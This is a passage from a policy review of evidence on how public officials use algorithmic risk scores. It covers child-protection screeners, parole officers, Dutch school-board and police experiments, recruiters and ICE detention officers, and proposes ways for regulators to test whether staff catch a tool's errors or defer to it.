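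The agency must also decide what counts as success. Senegal's inspectors looked as good as the score in 2021 when judged by evasion rates, and better when judged by fines. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) ranks audits in Pakistan by the money an audit recovers at once, its effect on tax paid in later years, and its cost. An inspector who passes over a large bill to audit a firm that will then pay properly for a decade may be right by the second measure, even though the choice looks wrong by the first.

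A gap of 15 points would still not prove that staff knew something outside the data, since the score might have ignored turnover or some other recorded fact. The agency should refit the score with everything it has on file and run the comparison again. Any advantage staff still have comes from things they know that are not in the files. The agency could start recording some of these, but Dakar suggests checking how accurately staff record a new item before the score relies on it.

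An equivalent test in Peru would divide analysts into three groups. Managers would assign cases in the first, and an algorithm that used data on each analyst's experience would assign them in the second. In the third, managers could swap cases on that algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León say designs that let managers override the algorithm still need direct testing. If the algorithm alone did as well as the managers, then what the managers knew was already in the personnel files. If managers improved its lists by swapping cases, the agency would have a good reason to keep letting them do so.

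## Whether staff catch a tool's mistakes

Staff can know much that a tool leaves out and still fail to notice when the tool is wrong. The best evidence comes from American child protection, where staff decide within minutes which families the state will investigate. Researchers there have studied several scoring tools while staff were using them, including one that displayed wrong scores because of a software fault.

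Child-protection staff compensated for many scores that were too low, even though they did not know the software was faulty. They compensated less well for scores that were too high.

### Deciding about a family in fifteen minutes

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county, where a team of about five social workers, including a supervisor, usually reviews a report of suspected abuse or neglect on the next weekday morning. The team members hear the caller's account and look up the family's past contact with the agency and the courts. They then discuss the report until everyone agrees on a response, which takes less than 15 minutes in about three-quarters of cases. The agency investigates about 30 percent of reports. Many of the families it doesn't investigate never learn that someone reported them.

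The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, which staff could look up themselves.

The score doesn't include the new allegation, so staff often have good reason to depart from it. A child with no history may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably get a high score even if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

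### What happened when staff could see the score

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Staff did not have to consult the score, but they usually did.

Children whose scores were visible went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. This result is not conclusive on its own, since chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). But all six hospital measures in the researchers' main index moved in the same direction, and the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just passes the usual 5 percent test (p = 0.046). For comparison, children the agency placed in foster care during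 the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

The agency achieved this without investigating more families. Repeat reports and foster care placements did not detectably change, although the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable change in placements. When the tool was temporarily unavailable, staff tried to open some children's scores but could not. These children fared about the same as the control group, which supports the view that the score itself made the difference.

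### How the score may have helped

With or without the tool, staff were about as likely to investigate a high-scoring child as a low-scoring one. Some high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to facts the score did not contain. They looked for signs of this in the teams' notes. When the score was visible, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team wrote "unclear" or talked for at least 15 minutes.

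There is better evidence that staff chose more accurately. Among children whom staff decided not to investigate, harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when staff could see the score. The agency investigated neither group, so staff had apparently become better at recognising which families they could leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when staff had the tool, compared with 6 percent without it. The difference in injuries is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the difference in harm narrowly misses that threshold.

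The explanation about attention is plausible but less certain. The researchers chose which words to count with their theory in mind, and the result for siblings and custody falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. They also could not rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded staff to think about the family's past. An agency could test this by giving some teams a short written history without a score.

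The trial's closest test of whether staff catch the tool's mistakes is its result for children who scored 20, the highest possible score, but whom staff did not investigate. When staff worked without the tool, such children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the average child in the control group. When staff had the tool, the difference was only 0.1. Staff who saw a score of 20 and still chose not to investigate therefore seem to have had good reason, though this reduction in harm also narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.070).

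### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The researchers took the control group, where staff had decided without seeing scores, and imagined that the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

When staff and the algorithm would have made the same choice, the researchers knew the outcome. When staff had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption favours the algorithm, because some of those investigations probably helped. When staff had passed over a child whom the algorithm would have picked, the researchers assumed that an investigation would have reduced harm, and they tried a range of values for the size of the reduction.

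Staff who could see the score did better than this generous estimate of the algorithm alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation. One standard deviation is about twice the difference between children in foster care and other children. However, staff's advantage could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that staff and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. Still, the estimate gives the agency little reason to let the algorithm decide alone.

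### Weak evidence on fairness

Before the trial's results, many people feared that the tool would harm disadvantaged children. In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller when staff could see the score, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but the February 2026 version withdraws it in a footnote, citing an error in how the statistical software compared the groups.

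Among children with below-median scores, staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the tool, the rates were similar. This finding rests on few children, since the sample included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points with the tool, but this estimate is imprecise.

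The researchers have firmer evidence about which children the algorithm would have picked on its own, because they needed only the scores to work this out. It would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff did without the algorithm.

The pattern was similar in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated that following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating 66 percent of reports involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others. Staff using the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent. They thus kept the gap at 9 points, the same as before the county had the tool, instead of letting it widen to 15. The figures do not show whether their decisions were more accurate.

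### When the displayed score was wrong

Allegheny's software fault, which entered zeros for some facts about a family's past, allows a more direct test of whether staff catch mistakes. The county's tool shows the screener the highest score of any child on the call. If a child's predicted risk of foster care placement is 18 or more out of 20, the tool also flags the call for investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

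Staff compensated well for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and around 30 percent of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that more than half of the investigations in the first group led the agency to open a case for the family, compared with 15 percent in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

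When a call should have had a flag but didn't, staff still investigated about as often as when the flag appeared, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on wrongly raised flags is less reassuring. Staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged calls and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so they rejected many of the mistaken flags. But in the fuller analysis that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2022, staff seemed more likely to investigate a family if the call had a mistaken flag than if it had none, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to further action. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, because the analysis includes only 41 calls with a mistaken flag. Staff may have accepted some flags because rejecting them meant asking a supervisor.

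Staff can make up for a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. Screeners did not know about the fault, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, and the county did not fix it until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch. Screeners had probably listened to the caller, read the family's records and formed their own view. This protected many of the families concerned, but it did not alert the county to the software fault. An agency therefore can't rely on staff decisions alone to reveal a fault. It also has to recalculate a sample of displayed scores and check that the results match.

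The fault was also a fairly gentle test, since most errors were small and staff could still look up the correct history.

### New and experienced screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova compared 76 screeners in the same county to see whether those who had always worked with the score relied on it more. Eleven were senior staff who had worked there regularly before and after the tool's launch, 16 were regular staff who had started after the launch, and 49 were temporary or occasional staff.

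The newer regular staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior staff did. For otherwise similar calls, each extra point on the score made senior staff 0.8 percentage points more likely to investigate and newer staff 1.1 percentage points more likely. Between scores of 1 and 20, the likelihood of investigating rises by about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for newer staff.

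Newer staff, however, were just as good at making up for scores that were too low. On calls without a flag, all three groups investigated about 14 or 15 percentage points more often when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. Staff therefore did not need experience of deciding without a score, at least in the tool's first two years. But the newer staff worked alongside senior colleagues, and an office where nobody had ever decided without a score might do worse.

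Across all calls, staff investigated about 12 percentage points more often when a score was too low, but only about 4 points less often when it was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that inflated scores may be harder to recognise, and that staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger. Records that changed after the call may also explain some of the inflated scores.

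The study did not measure how the children fared, so it can't show whether senior staff were right to rely on the score a little less or to investigate more often overall.

### A second county with a similar tool

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a tool much like Colorado's in another western county, which introduced it in December 2021. Vaithianathan led development of the tool in the Colorado trial. Screening teams had an hour to discuss up to four reports, and only the morning teams could see the score.

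According to the study, the tool led to slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families and sent some other families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. These effects faded over time, although staff consulted the tool more often. The screen's design may also have influenced decisions, since investigations became more common where the displayed colour changed from orange to red, but not at most other colour changes.

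These results deserve little weight. The researchers say they could not make their planned before-and-after comparison because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating the morning and afternoon meetings held before the tool was introduced. After its introduction, the morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and the afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. The estimated reduction in investigations therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustments.

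Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted foster care placements better than staff decisions did. They suggest that an agency might require an investigation for every high score unless the team gives a reason to override it. Grimon and Mills, however, concluded that a similar rule would achieve little in the Colorado county, because staff who could see the score were already identifying most of the high-scoring children who were in danger.

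The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure decisions against different outcomes. Designers had trained the tool to predict foster care placement, so it has an advantage when placement is the outcome measured. Staff were instead trying to decide whether a family needed a visit now.

### Parole officers who override in both directions

Overrides by parole officers in Georgia look successful at first sight. A score from 1 to 10 sets the recommended level of supervision for someone released from prison, but officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cut-off between levels. Powell works for the state's parole agency. Officers followed the recommendation in 74 percent of cases, chose stricter supervision in 15 percent and more lenient supervision in 11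 percent.

The researchers used the random assignment of parolees to officers to estimate the effects of overrides. Stricter overrides reduced the share of people rearrested within three years. More lenient overrides had no significant effect, so the agency apparently saved some effort without causing more crime.

This does not show that officers caught the tool's mistakes. Stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so officers might have got a good result even by picking people at random. To show that officers chose well, the researchers would have to find that stricter supervision helped the people chosen more than it would have helped others with the same score. The result for lenient overrides is just as ambiguous, because the two levels of supervision may not differ much in practice.

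Officers may also have overridden the tool for reasons other than correcting its forecast. People they supervised more strictly than the tool recommended had an average of 1.3 earlier arrests for violence, compared with 0.9 for those whose recommendation they followed. The tool already took these arrests into account. Officers may have given the arrests more weight because a violent crime does more harm than a theft, while the tool predicted reoffending of any kind.

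### How inspectorates compare

Child-protection staff heard a new allegation that the score did not include. Inspectors also have new information when a complaint or an accident prompts a visit. But agencies use rankings mainly to choose sites that nobody has complained about, and for those sites the inspector may have only the same past records as the tool. Inspectors will then have less chance of catching a mistake than the child-protection staff did. Import reviewers at the FDA are in a better position than these inspectors because they have a particular shipment to consider and can ask the importer for more information.

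Screeners could also open the records behind the score. Regulatory staff don't always have this access. Senegal's tax inspectors had trouble getting data that linked a firm's records across offices, and Boston's restaurant inspectors received lists of restaurants without the predictions behind them. An inspector who sees only a name on a list can't tell whether the software has confused the business with another one. Access to the underlying records is probably easier for an inspectorate to copy than the other conditions that helped the screeners.

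Team discussion is less common in inspectorates, where one person often covers a district. King County's paired visits and weekly meetings were part of an experiment rather than its normal routine. But staff may not need a team to catch a tool's mistakes. Allegheny's screeners took calls individually and reported to a supervisor, and they still made up for low scores. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills could not detect a difference in the tool's effect on harm between larger and smaller teams. In the flight simulator experiments described earlier, two people missed as many problems as one.

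Inspectors get quicker feedback than screeners. A food inspector knows by the end of a visit whether a high-scoring kitchen was dirty, while a screening team may never learn what happened to a family it left alone. But the inspector learns nothing about a low-scoring café she skipped unless a customer complains or falls ill. She is therefore likely to notice scores that are too high but miss those that are too low. That would be the reverse of what happened in Allegheny, and more dangerous for the public.

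For these reasons, the child-protection results apply most to regulatory staff who review individual cases with a full file and new information, and least to inspectors who receive a ranked list of sites without the underlying records.

### How a regulator could test its own staff

In survey experiments on automation bias, researchers can give officials wrong advice about invented cases. A food regulator could give its staff wrong scores for real cafés, as long as it visited every café involved soon afterwards.

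Suppose the regulator takes 200 cafés with a correct score of 8 out of 10. It shows half of them, chosen at random, as 8 and the other half as 3. It adds 100 cafés with a correct score of 3, shown as 3. Officers then use their normal records to choose which cafés to visit this month. They choose 70 of the cafés correctly shown as 8 and 20 of those correctly shown as 3. If they relied only on the displayed score, they would also choose about 20 of the cafés wrongly shown as 3. If the wrong score made no difference, they would choose about 70. Suppose they choose 50:

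(50 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 0.6.

Officers have then made up for 60 percent of the error. The regulator would repeat the test with scores that are too high, since staff may be much better at catching one kind of mistake than the other. Visiting all the cafés afterwards would keep the experiment from leaving a dangerous kitchen undetected, and would show whether the scores the regulator had treated as correct were accurate.

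The regulator would have to warn officers that it might alter some scores, and the warning could make them more careful than usual. The regulator could reduce this problem by spreading the altered scores over a year. It could also learn from accidental faults, as Allegheny did, if it stored every displayed score with the data used to calculate it.

The most useful variation would let half of the offices open the records behind each score. If those offices made up for 60 percent of the error and the other offices made up for only 20 percent, the regulator would know that its human check depended on access to the records. The regulator should also give officers a simple way to report a suspicious score, and count how many of the altered scores they report. If officers choose the right cafés but don't report the suspicious scores, the regulator won't learn of the next real fault.

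## Whether staff defer too much or accept only the advice they like

Allegheny's screeners investigated many families whose displayed scores were far too low, so they were not simply obeying the software. Staff elsewhere may defer more, or may follow a tool mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Survey experiments have found little general deference to algorithms. In US immigration records, however, officers accepted almost every recommendation to detain someone and rejected most recommendations to release.

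### Choosing which teacher to let go

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

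The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation and sometimes had the best, so participants had to decide which evidence to believe. The researchers counted how many dismissed that teacher. If people defer to computers in particular, more participants should dismiss the teacher when they think an algorithm produced the score.

Participants were not clearly more likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants in any of the three experiments. In the first, with 605 members of the public (who can sit on Dutch school boards), 11.5 percent followed the algorithm and 11.9 percent followed the consultants. In the second, with 904 people, 10.8 percent followed the algorithm and 9.5 percent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies,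 only 4.8 percent followed the algorithm, compared with 8.6 percent who followed the consultants.

This is good evidence against a special deference to computers, at least in surveys, but it doesn't show that people used the score well. Anyone who believed the 95 percent claim had a strong reason to prefer the score to one personnel officer's opinion, yet about four in five participants followed the opinion. The task had no right answer, so they may have been sensibly cautious or may have rejected good advice. The task also showed the conflicting evaluation on the same screen as the score, so it could not detect the kind of automation bias in which a case analyst trusts a score too much and never opens the file that contradicts it.

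The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, the teacher who scored 4 had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The others saw a typical Dutch surname. The researchers analysed only participants of Dutch descent. The table gives the percentage who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
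|---|---|---|---|
| Public (second experiment) | Algorithm | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Public (second experiment) | Consultants | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Civil servants (third experiment) | Algorithm | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Civil servants (third experiment) | Consultants | 10.7 | 7.1 |

Across both sources, members of the public followed the low score 12.3 percent of the time for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 percent for the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The evidence is weak, because the difference is significant at the 5 percent level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). The researchers justify the one-sided test by having predicted the direction in advance. Among participants who had read the task properly, the gap was smaller and no longer significant.

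Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that people are less selective with algorithms than with consultants, but it gives only weak evidence that they are selective with algorithms at all.

### Why the civil servants answered differently

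The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0 percent) than the Dutch one (8.3 percent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was a reaction to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory risk algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants named the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

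The researchers' best evidence comes from the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. In this group, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, not a significant difference. So the distrust of algorithms seems to have come mainly from people who knew something about them. But those people may have been sceptical before the scandal, and the comparison concerns trust in algorithms, not the treatment of the two teachers.

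The civil servants favoured El Amrani about as much when the score came from consultants, so distrust of algorithms cannot explain the different treatment of the teachers. Greater awareness of discrimination could explain it, or a wish to look fair, since the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider the second possibility but find a sincere reaction more plausible. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the scandal would have strengthened both motives.

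Professional training is another possible explanation, but the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. The civil servants were also older than the public sample (55 on average, compared with 47 or 48), more often male and better educated, but none of these traits detectably affected how the public treated the two teachers.

Repeating the survey with civil servants now would help distinguish a reaction to a scandal from an effect of training, because only the reaction should fade as people forget the scandal. In the conference abstract *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a different follow-up, in which they plan to tell some participants beforehand that they will have to account for their decisions and see whether this reduces selective adherence.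 The abstract gives no results.

### Police officers and advice they already agree with

Officials can also be selective without relying on ethnic stereotypes, by trusting advice that fits their professional experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this with 124 Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’*. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

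The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which spot they would favour from experience. For example, officers said that cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by fast car on a highway, so officers would favour the spot near the highway. The system randomly recommended the favoured spot to some officers and the other spot to the rest.

On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 when it matched police experience and 4.9 when the advice contradicted that experience. Officers who trusted the advice more were slightly more likely to follow it. The study's estimates imply that a difference in trust of about 0.4 points would raise the chance of following the advice from 50 percent to about 52 percent. Officers may have preferred the familiar spot for reasons other than trust in the system.

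Selten and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, but some of it is what an unbiased officer would do. Suppose an officer and a tool each pick the right one of two places 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84.

When the officer and the tool disagree, each has a 50 percent chance of being right, so she should trust the tool much more when it agrees with her. She is biased only if she discounts contrary advice by more than her own record justifies. The experiment could not test this because the robbers were imaginary, so there was no correct answer about where they went.

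Officers like these can correct a tool when its output conflicts with good experience, but they will probably accept its errors if they make the same ones themselves. Shared errors are likely when the tool was trained on the officers' own past decisions.

### What explanations change

Explanations had no significant effect on the police officers' trust in the advice, although designers often hope that giving reasons will lead staff to judge advice on its merits. Some of the officers saw a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by the highway, and they noticed the extra detail. When the advice contradicted their experience, average trust was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, so a larger study might find a small benefit.

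More trust is not necessarily better. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes an experiment in which retired police officers and lay people used a predictive policing tool. Explanations that combined text and pictures made the retired officers trust the tool more but did not lead to better decisions. No form of explanation helped people trust the tool only when they should.

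In Dutch experiments on a police tool that advises citizens, explanations of any form increased both trust and behaviour based on trust, according to *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024). The paper suggests that citizens may simply appreciate the government's effort to explain. More trust may be welcome in a public service, but an explanation helps an inspector only if it makes her more likely to reject bad advice as well as to accept good advice. Agencies should therefore test explanations for both effects.

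### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the advice

For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants used either a discriminatory tool or a fairer one, and their pay depended on how well they chose. They were not public officials, but their jobs involved making decisions about applicants.

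The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from a generic model, a fair model, or no model. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

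According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the model was biased. Deciding by coin toss would have matched the advice in 50 percent. The Commission has described this result in two ways, both consistent with the data. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a tool that had not been programmed for fairness as one that had.

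Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals without advice favoured women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The generic model consistently pushed decisions in the same direction, so its small effects added up. A biased tool may therefore do harm even if an agency's staff seldom follow it.

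Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion and followed the tools more often when the advice matched their own preferences. But more frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that the advice influenced them, since a recruiter who prefers men and ignores the tool will still agree with it more often when it recommends a man. Comparison with the group that received no advice is a better test. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much in that group as in the groups with advice, so the tools neither strengthened nor weakened those preferences.

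The label "algorithm aversion" is also uncertain, because no group received the same advice from a human, and participants may have disliked advice from anyone. Most would have earned more by always following the tool, but the tool's advantage may be overstated because the researchers had trained its models on the applicants' own results.

Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed biased advice more closely than the Dutch school boards did. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how they picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the bias in simulated AI suggestions. This may be because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which left participants nothing else to choose by, whereas the school boards had a written evaluation that contradicted the advice.

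### Immigration officers who accepted one kind of advice

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people while their deportation cases proceed. Koulish and Evans (2020) describe the procedure in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. The tool rates a person's risk to public safety and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It originally recommended release, detention with the chance of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer accepts the recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

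ICE later removed two of these options. A court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) infers from ICE's data that the tool stopped recommending bond around February 2015 and release around June 2017.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) studied the second change. When the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. US bail judges showed the opposite pattern in one study that Hausman cites, overriding only 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

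The officers accepted the tool's severe advice and rejected most of its lenient advice, so they were not deferring to it in general. The data contained no demographic information, so they cannot show whether officers' acceptance of the advice also varied by ethnic group.

Yet the tool did influence officers. On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the tool's release recommendation and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The share of people released fell abruptly from around 10 percent to 5. If officers had used the tool only as cover for decisions they had already made, the change should have had little effect. Officers overrode detention advice only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

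ICE had made a policy decision and carried it out through the software, so officers may have read the new recommendations as instructions from their managers. Their compliance should not be taken as trust in the algorithm's accuracy. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they followed detention advice so closely.

More recent figures show the same reluctance to release people. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 3.5 percent. Staff had not sufficiently justified the decision in 71 percent of a sample of these releases.

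Even this low rate overstates how much officers deferred, because the law requires ICE to detain some people whatever their risk. In those cases, officers have no lawful alternative to the tool's advice. Koulish and Evans found that this requirement applied to about 35 percent of the people in the New York office's records. The rate also leaves out people whom officers never assessed. In 2023 ICE skipped the assessment for a third of the people it detained, and in Denver staff completed only a quarter of the required assessments.

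### How ICE fitted the tool to its officers

High agreement can also mean that an agency has changed its tool to suit its staff. Koulish and Calvo's *The Human Factor* (2019) examined 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of its tool. Officers objected to the early versions so often that the administration repeatedly added, removed and reweighted risk factors to reduce their dissent.

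With the version of the tool that ICE used around the 2012 election, officers disagreed with 33 percent of low ratings for public safety risk and 18 percent of high ones. By 2015 and 2016, the figures were 20 and 2 percent, so officers still objected far more often to low ratings than to high ones. At least some of the drop came from changes to the tool, so the later records alone don't show that officers had learned to trust it.

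Officers also changed how often they objected while the software stayed the same. In 2016, their dissent rate roughly tripled, from about 4 to almost 14 percent, as the presidential election approached. Their union endorsed Donald Trump on Monday, 26 September. Officers dissented from 26 percent of low public-safety ratings over a 44-day period around that date, but from 43.5 percent on the day after the endorsement and 53.1 percent the day after that. This increase covers only two days, and the mix of cases may have changed. However, Koulish and Calvo adjusted for the cases each office was handling and still found that officers treated low ratings increasingly harshly as both the 2012 and the 2016 elections approached.

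These findings make an override rate hard to interpret without knowing its history. Koulish and Evans report that officers in New York began to dissent from the tool in February 2017, four months before ICE removed the release option. The new software then made the officers' preference the default.

### Why surveys and live records disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The surveys randomly varied the advice or its source. The live records mostly show agreement, including cases where staff would have made the same decision without a tool. Hausman's study is the exception, because the sudden change in 2017 shows the tool's own effect.

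Disagreeing is also easier in a survey. A participant in the Dutch experiments could reject the score with one click, while an ICE officer had to write a reason and then convince a supervisor. Boston's restaurant inspectors, who could skip a restaurant the algorithms recommended without doing either, visited fewer than a third of the recommended restaurants. The inspectors and ICE officers differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the effort required to disagree may matter as much as trust in the tool.

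A heavy workload should make written objections rarer, and Koulish and Calvo expected it to reduce the officers' harsher treatment of low-risk cases too. They found that busier offices were less harsh on these cases under the version of the tool from around 2012, but harsher under the one from 2015 and 2016.

Repeated use of a tool could make staff more or less deferential. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that staff may become more deferential after long experience with a reliable system, as pilots do, and a survey with one decision cannot detect this. But ICE officers disagreed with their tool more often in 2016, after years of using it. Experience may increase deference only when staff can see that the tool is usually right, and ICE officers seldom learn whether someone they detained would have absconded.

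Survey participants also have less at stake. Their jobs don't depend on their decisions about an imaginary school, so they are free to give answers that make them look thoughtful and fair. For an ICE officer, a release that goes wrong is much harder to defend than an unnecessary detention, so fear of blame could produce the one-sided overrides in the agency's records.

Regulators should therefore be careful with both kinds of evidence. The surveys better show how staff respond when contradictory evidence is easy to see. ICE's records are more relevant where a tool sets a default that staff must argue against, as it might for reviewers of food imports. They are less relevant to an inspector who is free to ignore the list she is given. Detention also carries political pressures that few food agencies face.

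### Separating deference from agreement

An agency could test its own staff by randomly varying the advice in real cases where either decision is reasonable. Suppose a food regulator takes 1,200 import shipments with risk scores close to the cut-off, half of them from a country whose products reviewers distrust. For each shipment, the software randomly recommends holding it, recommends releasing it, or shows no advice. Laboratory staff then test a sample from every shipment before it goes on sale, whatever the reviewer decided.

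Suppose reviewers without advice hold 60 percent of the shipments from the distrusted country and 40 percent of the others. If they defer to the tool in general, a recommendation to hold might raise both figures by 15 points and a recommendation to release might lower both by 15. If they are selective, their decisions will change more when the advice matches their existing view of the country. For the distrusted country, advice to hold might raise the figure from 60 to 85 percent, while advice to release might lower it only to 55. For the other shipments, advice to hold might raise the figure from 40 to only 45 percent, while advice to release might lower it to 15.

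The group without advice is essential because agreement alone can overstate deference. In the selective case, reviewers agree with 85 percent of recommendations to hold shipments from the distrusted country, but they would have held 60 percent of those shipments anyway, so the advice accounts for only 25 percentage points.

The laboratory results would then show whether the reviewers were wrong to be selective. If shipments from the distrusted country failed testing more often than others with the same score, the reviewers knew about a risk that the score didn't reflect. If the failure rates were the same, the reviewers were acting on prejudice.

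The regulator should also vary how much extra work it takes to disagree with the tool. Half the reviewers could write a one-line reason for every decision, and the other half only when they override the tool. If the first group overrides more often, some of the second group's agreement comes from avoiding paperwork. The test should run for at least a year of ordinary work, because reviewers who know they are in a short experiment may behave like survey participants.

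## How targets, blame and management shape use

Fear of blame may help explain why ICE officers so rarely released anyone against their tool's advice. Organisations influence how staff use software through rules about who answers for mistakes, and through managers' decisions about what to count, what "risk" means and who enters the data. The strongest evidence on any of these influences comes from a study of American judges. Most research on inspectors uses surveys and interviews, which record how staff describe their work but seldom establish what caused them to work that way.

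### How a recommendation can reduce blame

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates a tool's prediction from its recommendation. A prediction estimates a likelihood, such as a moderate risk that a defendant will miss a court date. A recommendation adds what to do about that risk, based on a cut-off that someone has to choose. Two agencies with the same predictions can therefore give opposite advice if they choose different cut-offs.

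Consider a judge who can demand money for a defendant's release or let him go without it. If the judge lets him go and he is arrested again, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge demands money and he stays in jail because he cannot pay, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved. In Albright's model, the judge demands money when

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention.

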